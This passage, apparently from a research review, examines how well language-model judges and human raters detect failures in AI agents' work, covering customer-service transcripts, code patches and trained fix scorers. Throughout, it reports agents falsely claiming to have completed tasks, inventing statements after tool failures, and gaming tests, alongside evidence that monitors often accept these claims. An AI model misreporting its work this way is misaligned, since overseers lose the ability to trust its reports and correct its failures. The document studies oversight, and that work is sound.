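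However, more evidence can lower a judge's precision. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's precision fell from 64.5% with the final screenshot alone to 62.1% when they added the accessibility tree.

A judge may also see the decisive action but fail to identify it as wrong. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated company for a working day, with other models playing its colleagues. Each task has specific checks, such as whether the agent waited for a manager's approval before making an offer. The judge reads a snapshot of the simulated world after the run and rules on each check. It agreed with two human reviewers on 142 of 150 runs and passed the other eight, which the reviewers had failed.

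The researchers then took the checks away and asked five models whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them accepted 62 to 78% of the runs that the judge with checks had failed. In two of these runs, an agent at a television station offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. The five models read each of the two runs three times and approved it every time. In 19 of the 30 readings, the model described the offer and judged it acceptable.

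Of the faults that the models let through, they failed to mention 47%, described and approved 39%, and recognised 14% as problems but accepted the run anyway. Clearer screenshots or fuller logs would do little to prevent the 39%, because the models had already found the relevant action and needed to know whose decision it was.

### Agreement with readers and agreement with outcomes

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act on photographs and documents sent by a simulated user. Three experts labelled the same 100 recorded runs, and by majority vote they failed 56 and passed 44. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, read the conversation, the tool calls and their results. It accepted 2 of the 56 failures (a false acceptance rate of 4%) and rejected 12 of the 44 successes (a false rejection rate of 27%).

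This shows that the LLM judge rates runs much as experts do, but more strictly. The study can't confirm that the experts were right, because they can miss the same faults as the judge. If a fault wasn't recorded, as with the dropped kettle refund, the experts and the judge would all accept the run, and the study would count their shared mistake as agreement.

Ma and colleagues also have a program that compares the final state of the simulated apps with the expected state, and its results can differ greatly from the judge's. The judge passed 36% of Gemini 3.0 Flash's runs and only 12% of those by Qwen 3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Qwen scored slightly higher on the state comparison, with 0.64 to Gemini's 0.62. Some of this difference is by design, because the program gives partial credit for a nearly correct state while the judge fails a run for one wrong detail. The difference doesn't prove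 that the judge was wrong, but nobody could have predicted it from the judge's 86% agreement with the experts.

In the phone study, a program could inspect the phone's state directly for 205 runs, and the published rates imply that it disagreed with the annotators on 11 of them. In 10 of those, the annotators accepted a run that the program rejected. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat the annotators as correct, and some of the program's checks may have been as rigid as the one for Acadia National Park. But the annotators may have accepted work that only looked finished, like the unsaved note. If the program was right every time, the annotators had a false acceptance rate of 7%.

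Reading the record is enough to answer some questions. For example, Nam and colleagues can use screenshots to settle whether a price was on the screen before an agent quoted it. But whether an order exists depends on the shop's database. Testing a judge on that kind of question requires an independent check, such as the database lookup that exposes a customer-service agent's false success or the hidden tests that run a coding agent's program. *AJ-Bench* (2026) instead tests judges that can inspect the environment themselves.

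## Why do transcript readers accept false reports of success?

When an agent says that it has issued a refund, moved a flight or changed an order, checking the database shows whether it did. Overseers who rely on text accept many false claims of this kind. The experiments provide stronger evidence for two explanations: some readers never see the agent's actions, and others see them but don't compare them closely with what the customer asked for or what the agent claims. There is only modest support for the explanation that confident wording misleads readers.

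### How often agents claim work they haven't done

Advani analysed 9,876 runs by customer-service agents from eight model families. The runs come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 1,730 of them failed the benchmark's check of the final database.

Some of these agents admitted that they had failed, so Advani searched each closing message for set phrases to separate them from the false successes. A failed run counted as a false success if its message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". The reverse pattern counted as an honest failure, and messages with both or neither kind of phrase counted as ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Human labels matched the search on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs, but the sample left out the ambiguous ones, so the true number of false successes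 could be higher.

False successes made up 45 to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3%, or 15 runs, in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can check the state independently, so it may contradict a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the benchmark's only domain of this kind and also differs from the others in other ways. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

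Advani's second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for payments, music and shopping. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to search for phrases to find their reports. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had reported a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had been reported as successes. This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, since the other two reported success whenever they finished.

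Some false reports start when a tool fails and its output doesn't show the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made something up after 10 to 25% of tool failures, but reported the failure honestly when the tool's reply stated it. An overseer reading the transcript has to infer an unstated failure from the same text that misled the agent.

### How well judges spot them

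For about 300 of the customer-service runs, Advani asked five models whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The table shows how well the models distinguished false successes from real ones, measured by AUROC (random guessing scores 0.5).

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
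| Closing message removed | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All the agent's messages removed | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Instruction to go turn by turn | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Full transcript and task specification | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | not tested | not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt. If a company sent a human reviewer the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious, the reviewer would see 13% of the false successes, compared with 10% if the company picked runs at random.

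The last row is the most surprising. The specification included a list of the actions a correct run should contain, so comparing the agent's calls with that list should be nearly mechanical, but the scores barely changed.

All five judges are old by late 2026. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four newer ones on 1,240 airline and retail conversations from the original τ-bench. These judges read the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed runs and rejected 19% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 made each kind of error in 25 to 28% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34 to 42%.

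GPT-6 Sol was highly skeptical, accepting only 7% of the failed runs but also rejecting 79% of the good ones. In nearly a third of its rejections of one agent's good runs, it cited a policy rule that the database check doesn't cover, so part of its disagreement with the check is over what counts as success.

For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of its accuracy on good runs and its accuracy on failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 0.74, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 0.62, and GPT-6 Sol 0.57. Three of the four are still below 0.65, even though the task should be somewhat easier because Li's failed runs include those in which the agent admitted failure.

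### Is confident wording the cause?

Advani argues that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Three of the judges rated runs with confident phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with phrases admitting failure, whatever the real outcome. When Advani compared failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure, all the judges rated the runs that admitted it as more like failures, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30 (0.5 is chance).

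This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every run in the second comparison had failed, and an agent's admission is good evidence of failure, so a sensible judge would act on it. The gap would appear even if judges ignored confident phrases and just noticed the admissions.

Deleting the closing message tests more directly whether its wording is the main cause. If it were, judges should have improved a good deal without the message. Their scores changed by between −0.02 and +0.08, where the standard error of a single score is roughly 0.04 with about 200 runs per comparison. Deleting everything the agent had written to the customer helped no more. In both conditions, judges still rated honest failures as more failure-like than false successes, so something in the tool calls and results must also have made the false successes look complete.

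AppWorld agents write no closing message, and Advani thinks judges there mistook a long series of calls for a finished job. The test used 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs, so it is a poor measure of how well judges detect failure. A judge that correctly rejected all 200 with equal confidence would score 0.5, close to the best judge's 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, however, which means it rated the false successes as more convincing than the honest failures. Length can't be the whole reason, because on the easiest tasks the false successes averaged 23 calls and the honest failures 37.

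### What word counts could find

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the labelled runs. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which go with false success, all without understanding the task. On customer-service tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A reviewer who looked at the 10% of runs that the classifier scored as most suspicious would see 72% of the false successes, although half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

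The text therefore contained a usable signal that the judges missed or misread. No classifier could have done this well if every false success had come from a fault the transcript didn't record, like the dropped kettle refund. The signal also appeared outside the agent's closing message. On an apparently easier version of the test, a classifier that never saw that message scored 0.92, while one that saw only that message scored 0.93.

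The signal the classifiers use may still have little to do with whether the refund exists. They were trained and tested on runs by the same agents, so they could learn which agents' habits and which kinds of request tend to go with failure. The labelling also helped them, because every false success contained a confident phrase by definition, while successful runs did not have to. When a classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge's. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company could use such a tool to decide which conversations to check, but it would first need verified outcomes of its own.

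The classifier for AppWorld scored 0.95 at separating false successes from honest failures, but the agent's own status report already makes that distinction. The result shows that a failing agent's calls predict whether it will admit the failure. Agents that repeatedly looked things up without changing anything tended to claim success, while those that tried the same purchase two or three times tended to admit they had failed.

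### Readers who see only the conversation

Companies often test a new customer-service agent by having one language model play the customers and another rate the conversations. They usually check the rating model against human ratings. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) checked both sets of ratings against the database outcome, again on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks.

Three lay raters scored 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only the text a customer would see and were told to rate satisfaction ("the feeling of being served, not the mechanics"). Nobody asked them whether the agent had succeeded. Their ratings agreed well with one another, and two language models' ratings agreed with theirs about as closely, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.85.

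The raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations a satisfaction score of 5 or more, and 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate across all 150 was almost the same (57.3%), so a satisfied rating predicted neither success nor failure. The same was true of the raters' scores for clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models rate about 3,700 conversations in two roles. The "customer" saw the same text as the human raters. The "supervisor" also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and had instructions to put policy and task resolution first.

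| Rater | Failures among conversations rated highly | Failures among all conversations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, rating satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model as customer | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The supervisor halved the failure rate among the conversations it accepted. Its ranking of 25 agents closely matched the database check's, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

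Even the supervisor missed some obvious omissions. In one run, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to the same colour, size and material. The agent made 12 of the 13 correct tool calls and reported that "both modifications" were complete, but it had left one pending order unchanged. The human raters gave the conversation 5.5 on average, and the models gave it 7 in both roles. The agent's report may well have been true of the orders it did change. To find the fault, a reader had to list the customer's pending orders and notice that one had no matching change.

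*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a similar case from a simulated company. An agent was asked whether a colleague named Jamie had been involved in creating a page in the company's document system on a certain day. It answered no and explained at length what it had found instead. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two language models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and Kimi's assessment included praise for checking "all Confluence activity on that date". Flynt's program compared the log of opened documents with a list of eleven relevant ones, and gave the answer 0 and the whole run 0.19.

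The two models saw only the question and the agent's prose, so they could not tell what the agent had opened. The case shows the risk of judging an agent from its self-report, but how the models would have done with the log is unknown. The log alone might not have been enough, since a reader would also need to know that the unopened page mattered.

### Telling detection from suspicion

In Bodhwani and colleagues' comparison, the supervisor had more evidence and was also asked a different question, so either could explain its better results. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separated the two using a simulated support desk with a written procedure. A script handles each case correctly, and a program then introduces one fault at a known step, such as paying a refund before checking that the customer is eligible. The main test set has 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, and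 100 clean runs.

Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the customer's request and the reply receives the same text for the faulty run and for the clean run it came from. Such a judge, based on the small open model Qwen2.5 14B, still flagged 34 to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Those catch rates are misleading on their own, because the judge tended to flag certain kinds of case whether or not anything had gone wrong. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds.

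Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags. If a judge flags 60 of 100 faulty refunds and 60 of the 100 clean originals, its catch rate is 60% and its paired discrimination is zero. If it flags only 5 of the clean originals, its paired discrimination is 0.55. A smaller 8B model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a catch rate of 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

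Mohammadi then varied the 14B judge's input and task. The figures give the judge's paired discrimination on the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps to detect these faults, and the instruction to check each step helped it catch the ones it otherwise missed. A judge that saw every step but was asked to assess the reply caught all the refunds made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool. In the original test, which told the model to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%.

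The same judge did badly on the fault that most resembles a false success, in which the agent follows the procedure correctly but adds an invented statement to its reply. In one case, the agent said it had also cancelled a subscription, though the record mentions none. The judge's paired discrimination on these runs was 0.18. It flagged one of the four invented statements all 8 times it appeared, but the other three only once in 42 runs. In the subscription case, it went through all six steps, found each in order, and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It usually discussed the reply in its explanations, and in 11 of the 41 misses it mentioned the invented statement and accepted it. The instruction made the judge compare each action with the procedure, but the judge rarely checked whether the actions supported the claims in the reply.

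Faults that arose on their own were also harder to catch. Mohammadi let the 14B model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a rule checker found faults in 13. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then, without doing anything else, sent a reply that read like a resolution.

Advani's judges gained nothing from going turn by turn, but Mohammadi's judge gained a great deal from checking each step. The most likely reason is that checking each step helps most when the judge has been told what each step should be. Mohammadi's judge had a written procedure to check against, and each introduced fault changed one step of a short, fixed routine. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt had the judge note what the agent said and what the tools returned, but apparently didn't include the company's policy.

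### When the judge can see the work itself

None of these studies assigned the agent's closing message at random, but Li did, using code. The agents were fixing reported problems in open-source software, and the projects' tests determined which fixes worked. Each of three judges assessed 2,100 proposed fixes under three conditions:

1. The judge saw the problem report and the code change.
2. It also saw the agent's closing message about that change.
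3. It saw a closing message that the same agent had written about a different problem.

The third condition tests whether any extra text from the agent would have the same effect. Li predicted that the agent's own message would make judges accept more of the about 820 failed fixes.

| Judge | Change in false acceptance rate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
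| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

None of the changes is distinguishable from zero, and every *p*-value is 1.0 after adjusting for the three judges tested. The unrelated message also made no detectable difference. The judges had room to get worse, because their median false acceptance rates across agents were between 40 and 66% in Li's main experiment, where they saw only the code. The test makes an average increase of more than about 1 to 3.5 points unlikely, depending on the judge, but it can't exclude a smaller increase or an effect limited to certain agents. Gemini's results varied between agents more than expected by chance, but that was one of several exploratory comparisons. Li tested only a closing message, so a judge reading the agent's whole transcript might respond differently.

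This apparent contradiction with Advani may come from a difference in the tasks. Li's judges could inspect the work itself, the code change, whereas a reader judging a refund has only the agent's message and the tools' replies. A closing message should matter more when the judge can't inspect the work directly. It may also be less informative for code if nearly every agent that submits a fix says that the fix works.

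The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions. Judges improved only slightly when Advani removed the closing message, and got no worse when Li added one. Judges do rate confident runs as more complete, as Advani observed, but neither experiment shows that the confident words cause most of the errors. Repeating Li's random assignment on refund and booking tasks would test that directly.

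A developer can give the judge questions that it can't answer from the agent's account alone. In a joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. To decide whether an agent had put passwords in an email, for example, the judge looked at the text passed to the email tool rather than the agent's description of it. For the cracked kettle, the judge would check whether the transcript contains a refund call for $60 against that order. This would expose a refund the agent never issued, but not one that the payment system dropped.

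## Can code be judged by reading it without running it?

A refund changes a database that the reader can't see, but a program's text determines most of what the program will do. In principle, a patient reader could work out whether a code change is right without running it. On short functions, recent LLM reviewers miss only about 1% of planted bugs, though they also reject some correct programs. They miss far more faults in fixes to large software projects, where they do best when they have a known correct fix to compare against.

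### What a code reader has to do

A reader first has to work out what the code should do, and the written requirement may be unclear or wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes an exercise to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The exercise's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The reader must decide whether to believe the description or the example.

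The reader then has to simulate the program. In another of Farrag's cases, a model reviewed a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and found that the next call would have the same arguments, so the function would never finish. The model could trace the calls because it had the whole function.

In a large project, the line that matters may be somewhere else. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, discuss two patches (proposed code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. Both should print the last two digits of a year:

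- `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`
- `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`

For the year 476, both patches seem to give 76, and a model that reasoned freely called them equivalent. But the surrounding file defines its own function named `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. A reader would have to search the file to discover this, because the patch alone doesn't show it.

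Missing code is even harder to notice. In a second Django case, one patch left out a necessary change to the code that handles user sessions. Nothing in the patch looked wrong. To find the fault, the reader had to know that the project had session tests that depended on the missing change.

### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 short Python problems from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each problem came with a correct program and a buggy one. The models read the requirement and one program, and decided whether the program met it. Jin and Chen asked for only a verdict in one prompt, a verdict and an explanation in a second, and a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program in a third.

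By Farrag's averages of the published results, the models rejected 42% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 61% when asked to explain and fix as well. The rejection rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and collection, by 4 to 52 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest increase, from 36% to 88% on MBPP. False acceptance fell, but only from 11.5% to 7.9% on average.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

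These figures depend on the programs labelled correct being correct, and Farrag's replication in November 2026 found that many weren't. Farrag reran the three prompts with six newer models and checked the labels against stronger tests. The tests released with the MBPP programs contained checks that the code never called, so any program that loaded would pass. MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so one wrong label could count against a model several times.

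The table gives the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected.

| Collection | Prompt | Jin and Chen | Farrag, original labels | Farrag, audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Verdict only | 34% | 10% | 6% |
| HumanEval | Explain and fix | 55% | 14% | 9% |
| MBPP | Verdict only | 53% | 20% | 12% |
| MBPP | Explain and fix | 71% | 29% | 18% |
| QuixBugs | Verdict only | 39% | 12% | 10% |
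| QuixBugs | Explain and fix | 57% | 18% | 15% |

In Farrag's replication, all six models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix. The relative increase was similar to the original, at about 1.4 to 1.5 times. However, even with the original labels, Farrag's models rejected about a third as many correct programs as Jin and Chen's. Newer models are an obvious explanation, but the settings and some instructions also changed, so we can't tell from the replication how much each contributed.

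The pooled false rejection rate across all the audited programs, including Java translations of HumanEval, was 10.6% when models gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also gave an explanation and fix. Farrag then ran the rejected programs on further inputs. Of the 424 programs that had passed the audit as correct, 79 failed on a valid input, in some cases only at a numeric limit such as an integer too large for Java to store. In one batch of 39 newly found defects that the tests had missed, a model that rejected the program had already named the defect in 29 cases.

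With the corrected labels, the false rejection rate drops to 3.7% when models give only a verdict and 5.9% when they also give an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for labeling errors mainly among the programs that models had rejected. The corrections also cast some doubt on Jin and Chen's reading of the models' reasons, since some of the "unsupported" complaints about logic may have been right.

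The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time. Other models, acting as judges, found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. These explanations and fixes are probably worth a few more false alarms to a developer who has to repair the code. If 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy, the corrected rates imply that a model asked to explain and fix would reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 good ones.

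Stronger models reject fewer correct programs when asked to explain and fix. On the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of them, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Why fixes to large projects are harder

The 1% false acceptance rate applies to short, self-contained functions with a planted bug. Li's judges, which never saw the maintainers' own fix or tests, accepted 40 to 66% of failed fixes to open-source projects. Failed fixes are probably also harder to recognise than planted bugs, because an agent usually submits a fix it has found no fault with.

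Ugare and Chandra tested how much a more thorough reading helps. They gave 170 pairs of patches to Claude Opus 4.5, with both patches in a pair written for the same bug, and asked whether the two would get the same test results. They chose deceptive pairs, including some in which the patches looked alike but only one worked. The model could search the project and read the tests but couldn't run either.

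The model was right 78% of the time when it reasoned freely. It then had to fill in a template stating what each patch changed, whether each test would pass, and which path through the code led to that result. Accuracy rose to 89%, and the model took nearly three times as many steps. In about half of the remaining errors, the model called two patches equivalent although only one passed, typically because it hadn't followed every relevant path or had missed a check in a test.

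In a second experiment, Ugare and Chandra compared 200 patches from one coding agent with the maintainers' fixes. Half the patches worked. Opus 4.5 classified 93% of them correctly with the template, 87% when it explored the project without the template, and 86% in a single reading of the problem and the patches. A program that only measured how similar each patch's text was to the maintainers' fix got 73%.

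The model did much better than Li's judges, but it had the maintainers' fix and the code of the tests that would decide the result. A reviewer of new work usually has neither. The model still made errors. When the source of an outside library wasn't available, it guessed what a function did from its name. It also sometimes found a real difference between two patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

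### Models trained to score fixes

Developers can train a scorer on thousands of past fixes with known test results, instead of asking a general model for a verdict. The scorer then predicts whether a new fix works, without running it. Developers want this because tests need a working copy of the project with all the software it depends on, which many private or old projects lack. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that such scorers can be less reliable than tests and may respond to style instead of function.

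Researchers can use a scorer to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Alternatively, they can have another model write tests and choose the attempt that passes the most. They reserve the maintainers' tests for checking the final choice. *R2E-Gym* (2025) and *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen fix worked.

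| Agent | Attempts to choose from | Single attempt | Chosen by model-written tests | Chosen by a trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% |

The 2025 scorer in the first row did about as well as tests, and Shum and colleagues' later one did clearly better. But the tests were weak. In *R2E-Gym*, on most problems, fewer than a fifth of the model-written tests distinguished good fixes from bad ones. Many failed to reproduce the bug or crashed because of errors in the test code, and a few passed wrong fixes and failed correct ones. Using the scorer to shortlist attempts and the tests to choose among them raised the result to 51%, so the two methods caught different faults.

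These scorers can also draw on execution results, because they read the agent's whole transcript, which can include the output of tests the agent ran. The R2E-Gym scorer's selections worked 42.8% of the time with the whole transcript and 37.6% with only the finished patch. The rest of the transcript can also mislead the scorer. When accepting one failed fix, it gave the most weight to the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases.

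Choosing the best of 32 attempts is also easier than deciding whether to accept a single one. Shum and colleagues' scorer had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, so it ranked a failed attempt above a successful one nearly a quarter of the time. Two of their early scorers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUROCs differed by 0.095. When the team used these scorers as rewards in training, the agent with the better scorer improved steadily, while the other agent's training collapsed.

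*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer that explores the project before judging a fix. The scorer receives the problem report, the maintainers' fix and the candidate fix, and writes two to four questions, such as whether other parts of the project could break. Helper agents search the code for answers, which the scorer uses to reach its verdict. Its AUROC was 0.72 on problems in several programming languages and 0.81 on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.4 without special training scored 0.76 and the best older scorer 0.67.

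The exploration helps when a good fix looks unusual. One candidate fixed a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib with different code from the maintainers'. An older scorer gave it 0.035 out of 1, while Dockerless checked both places where the fix had to take effect and gave it 0.996. The questions made less difference on average, because the scorer reached 0.78 without them. Most of its lead over older scorers must come from something else, perhaps its training or the maintainers' fix.

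Zeng and colleagues also used the scorer's verdicts to train an agent, which then solved 62.0% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. An agent trained with real test results solved 62.4%. Both agents started from a model that already solved 60.6%, so the small gap between them is only weak evidence that the scorer can replace tests in training. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, training with the scorer made almost no difference (35.3% before and 35.2% after), but training with tests added only 0.4 points.

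### Two judges with different questions

Two further studies show how much a judge's accuracy depends on what it has to predict. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines coding-agent training tasks whose tests accept some wrong fixes. A model wrote extra tests to close these gaps. An LLM judge then read each new test and decided whether it would reject a particular wrong fix, and Rajan ran the tests to see whether they did. A useful test had to pass on the correct fix and fail on the wrong one.

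Of the judge's claims that a test would work, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and only 31 of those were right. Of the other tests, 14 failed on both the correct fix and the wrong one, and 16 passed on both. The judge's predictions agreed with the actual results with a kappa of 0.41 across 168 pairs of a test and a wrong fix. These pairs included only tests that passed on the correct fix and wrong fixes that could be applied.

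In the run that allows the clearest comparison, the judge rated 7 of 8 faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests. Running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs. The sample was small and the standard was strict, since the tests had to reject every known wrong fix for a task. The error still mattered, because the first version of Rajan's paper, in June 2026, relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. Rajan added the execution checks later.

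*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a judge of patches for crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The judge agreed with 71 of 79 manual comparisons from earlier work, or 90%. It wrongly called 3 of 54 non-equivalent patches equivalent and missed 5 of 25 equivalent ones, for a kappa of about 0.76. Huang and colleagues chose the best of four models on these same 79 cases, so the 90% may be slightly too high, but the worst of the four still got 86%.

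This judge had the kernel developer's fix and the message describing it. It had to decide whether the agent's patch had exactly the same structure and logic, apart from variable names, which is mostly a comparison of two texts. Rajan's judge instead had to predict how a test would behave on two versions of a program, where a wrong file path or one reversed condition was enough to change the answer.

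The kernel judge's verdict is also weaker evidence of whether a patch works. In Huang and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 4.5's patches stopped the crash in 74% of cases but matched the developer's fix in only 20%. Many of the others may be valid repairs written differently. But some avoid the crash by skipping the faulty code or hiding the error, so a successful run doesn't prove that a patch is good either. Huang and colleagues conclude only that the true share of valid fixes lies between 20% and 74%.

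### When to run the code

Reading works well when the reader can see everything that matters. A model can check a short function against a clear requirement, explain where a bug is, or compare a patch with a known good fix. It can also help pick the most promising of several attempts. Running the code is necessary when the answer depends on how a change interacts with the rest of a large project, on a library whose source the reader can't see, or on whether a new test catches the fault it targets.

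Faults that depend on timing are another reason to run code, and one run may not reveal them. Some kernel crashes happen only occasionally, so Huang and colleagues tried to trigger each crash 25 times. Among 5,340 patched kernels, 51 crashed for the first time between the 21st and 25th attempts. Each trial during an agent's work took about 19 minutes on average and cost an estimated 28 cents, which explains why developers would like a reader to replace these trials.

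Runs that take little compute can remove many errors before anyone starts reading. Running Rajan's new tests on the correct fix eliminated 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result, some for mistakes as basic as a wrong import path. Among the remaining tests, the judge's claims of success were right in 62% of the cases that running could settle.

A developer can also use a reader's objection to decide what to run. If the reader says a function fails for negative numbers, the developer can run it on one. Farrag confirmed many disputed defects this way. Giving the models results for the examples already in the requirement helped much less. It lowered false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels and had no clear effect on the corrected labels, perhaps because many of the defects lay in cases the examples didn't cover.

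A reviewer that can run code may still not test the program it is reviewing. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run code while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program, so it tested its fix without checking whether the original had the fault.

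## What do readers catch that automatic checks miss?

The tests and database checks that serve as reference outcomes cover only what someone thought to check, and some check the wrong thing. People and models reading agents' work have found patches that pass every test but that no project would want, agents that reached the right result by breaking rules or copying the answer, and tests that reject correct solutions.

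### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 patches that five AI models wrote to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two of the four maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

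The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same problems, all of which their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people, although they knew that some did and may have recognised a few. They accepted only about 68% of the human patches, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad.

METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

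On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points above the unadjusted ones. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Based on the adjusted rate, a little over 40% of the patches that passed the tests would still fail review. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

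The adjustment is rough because it rests on only 47 human patches. The maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54 to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43 and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But strict reviewing doesn't fully explain the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

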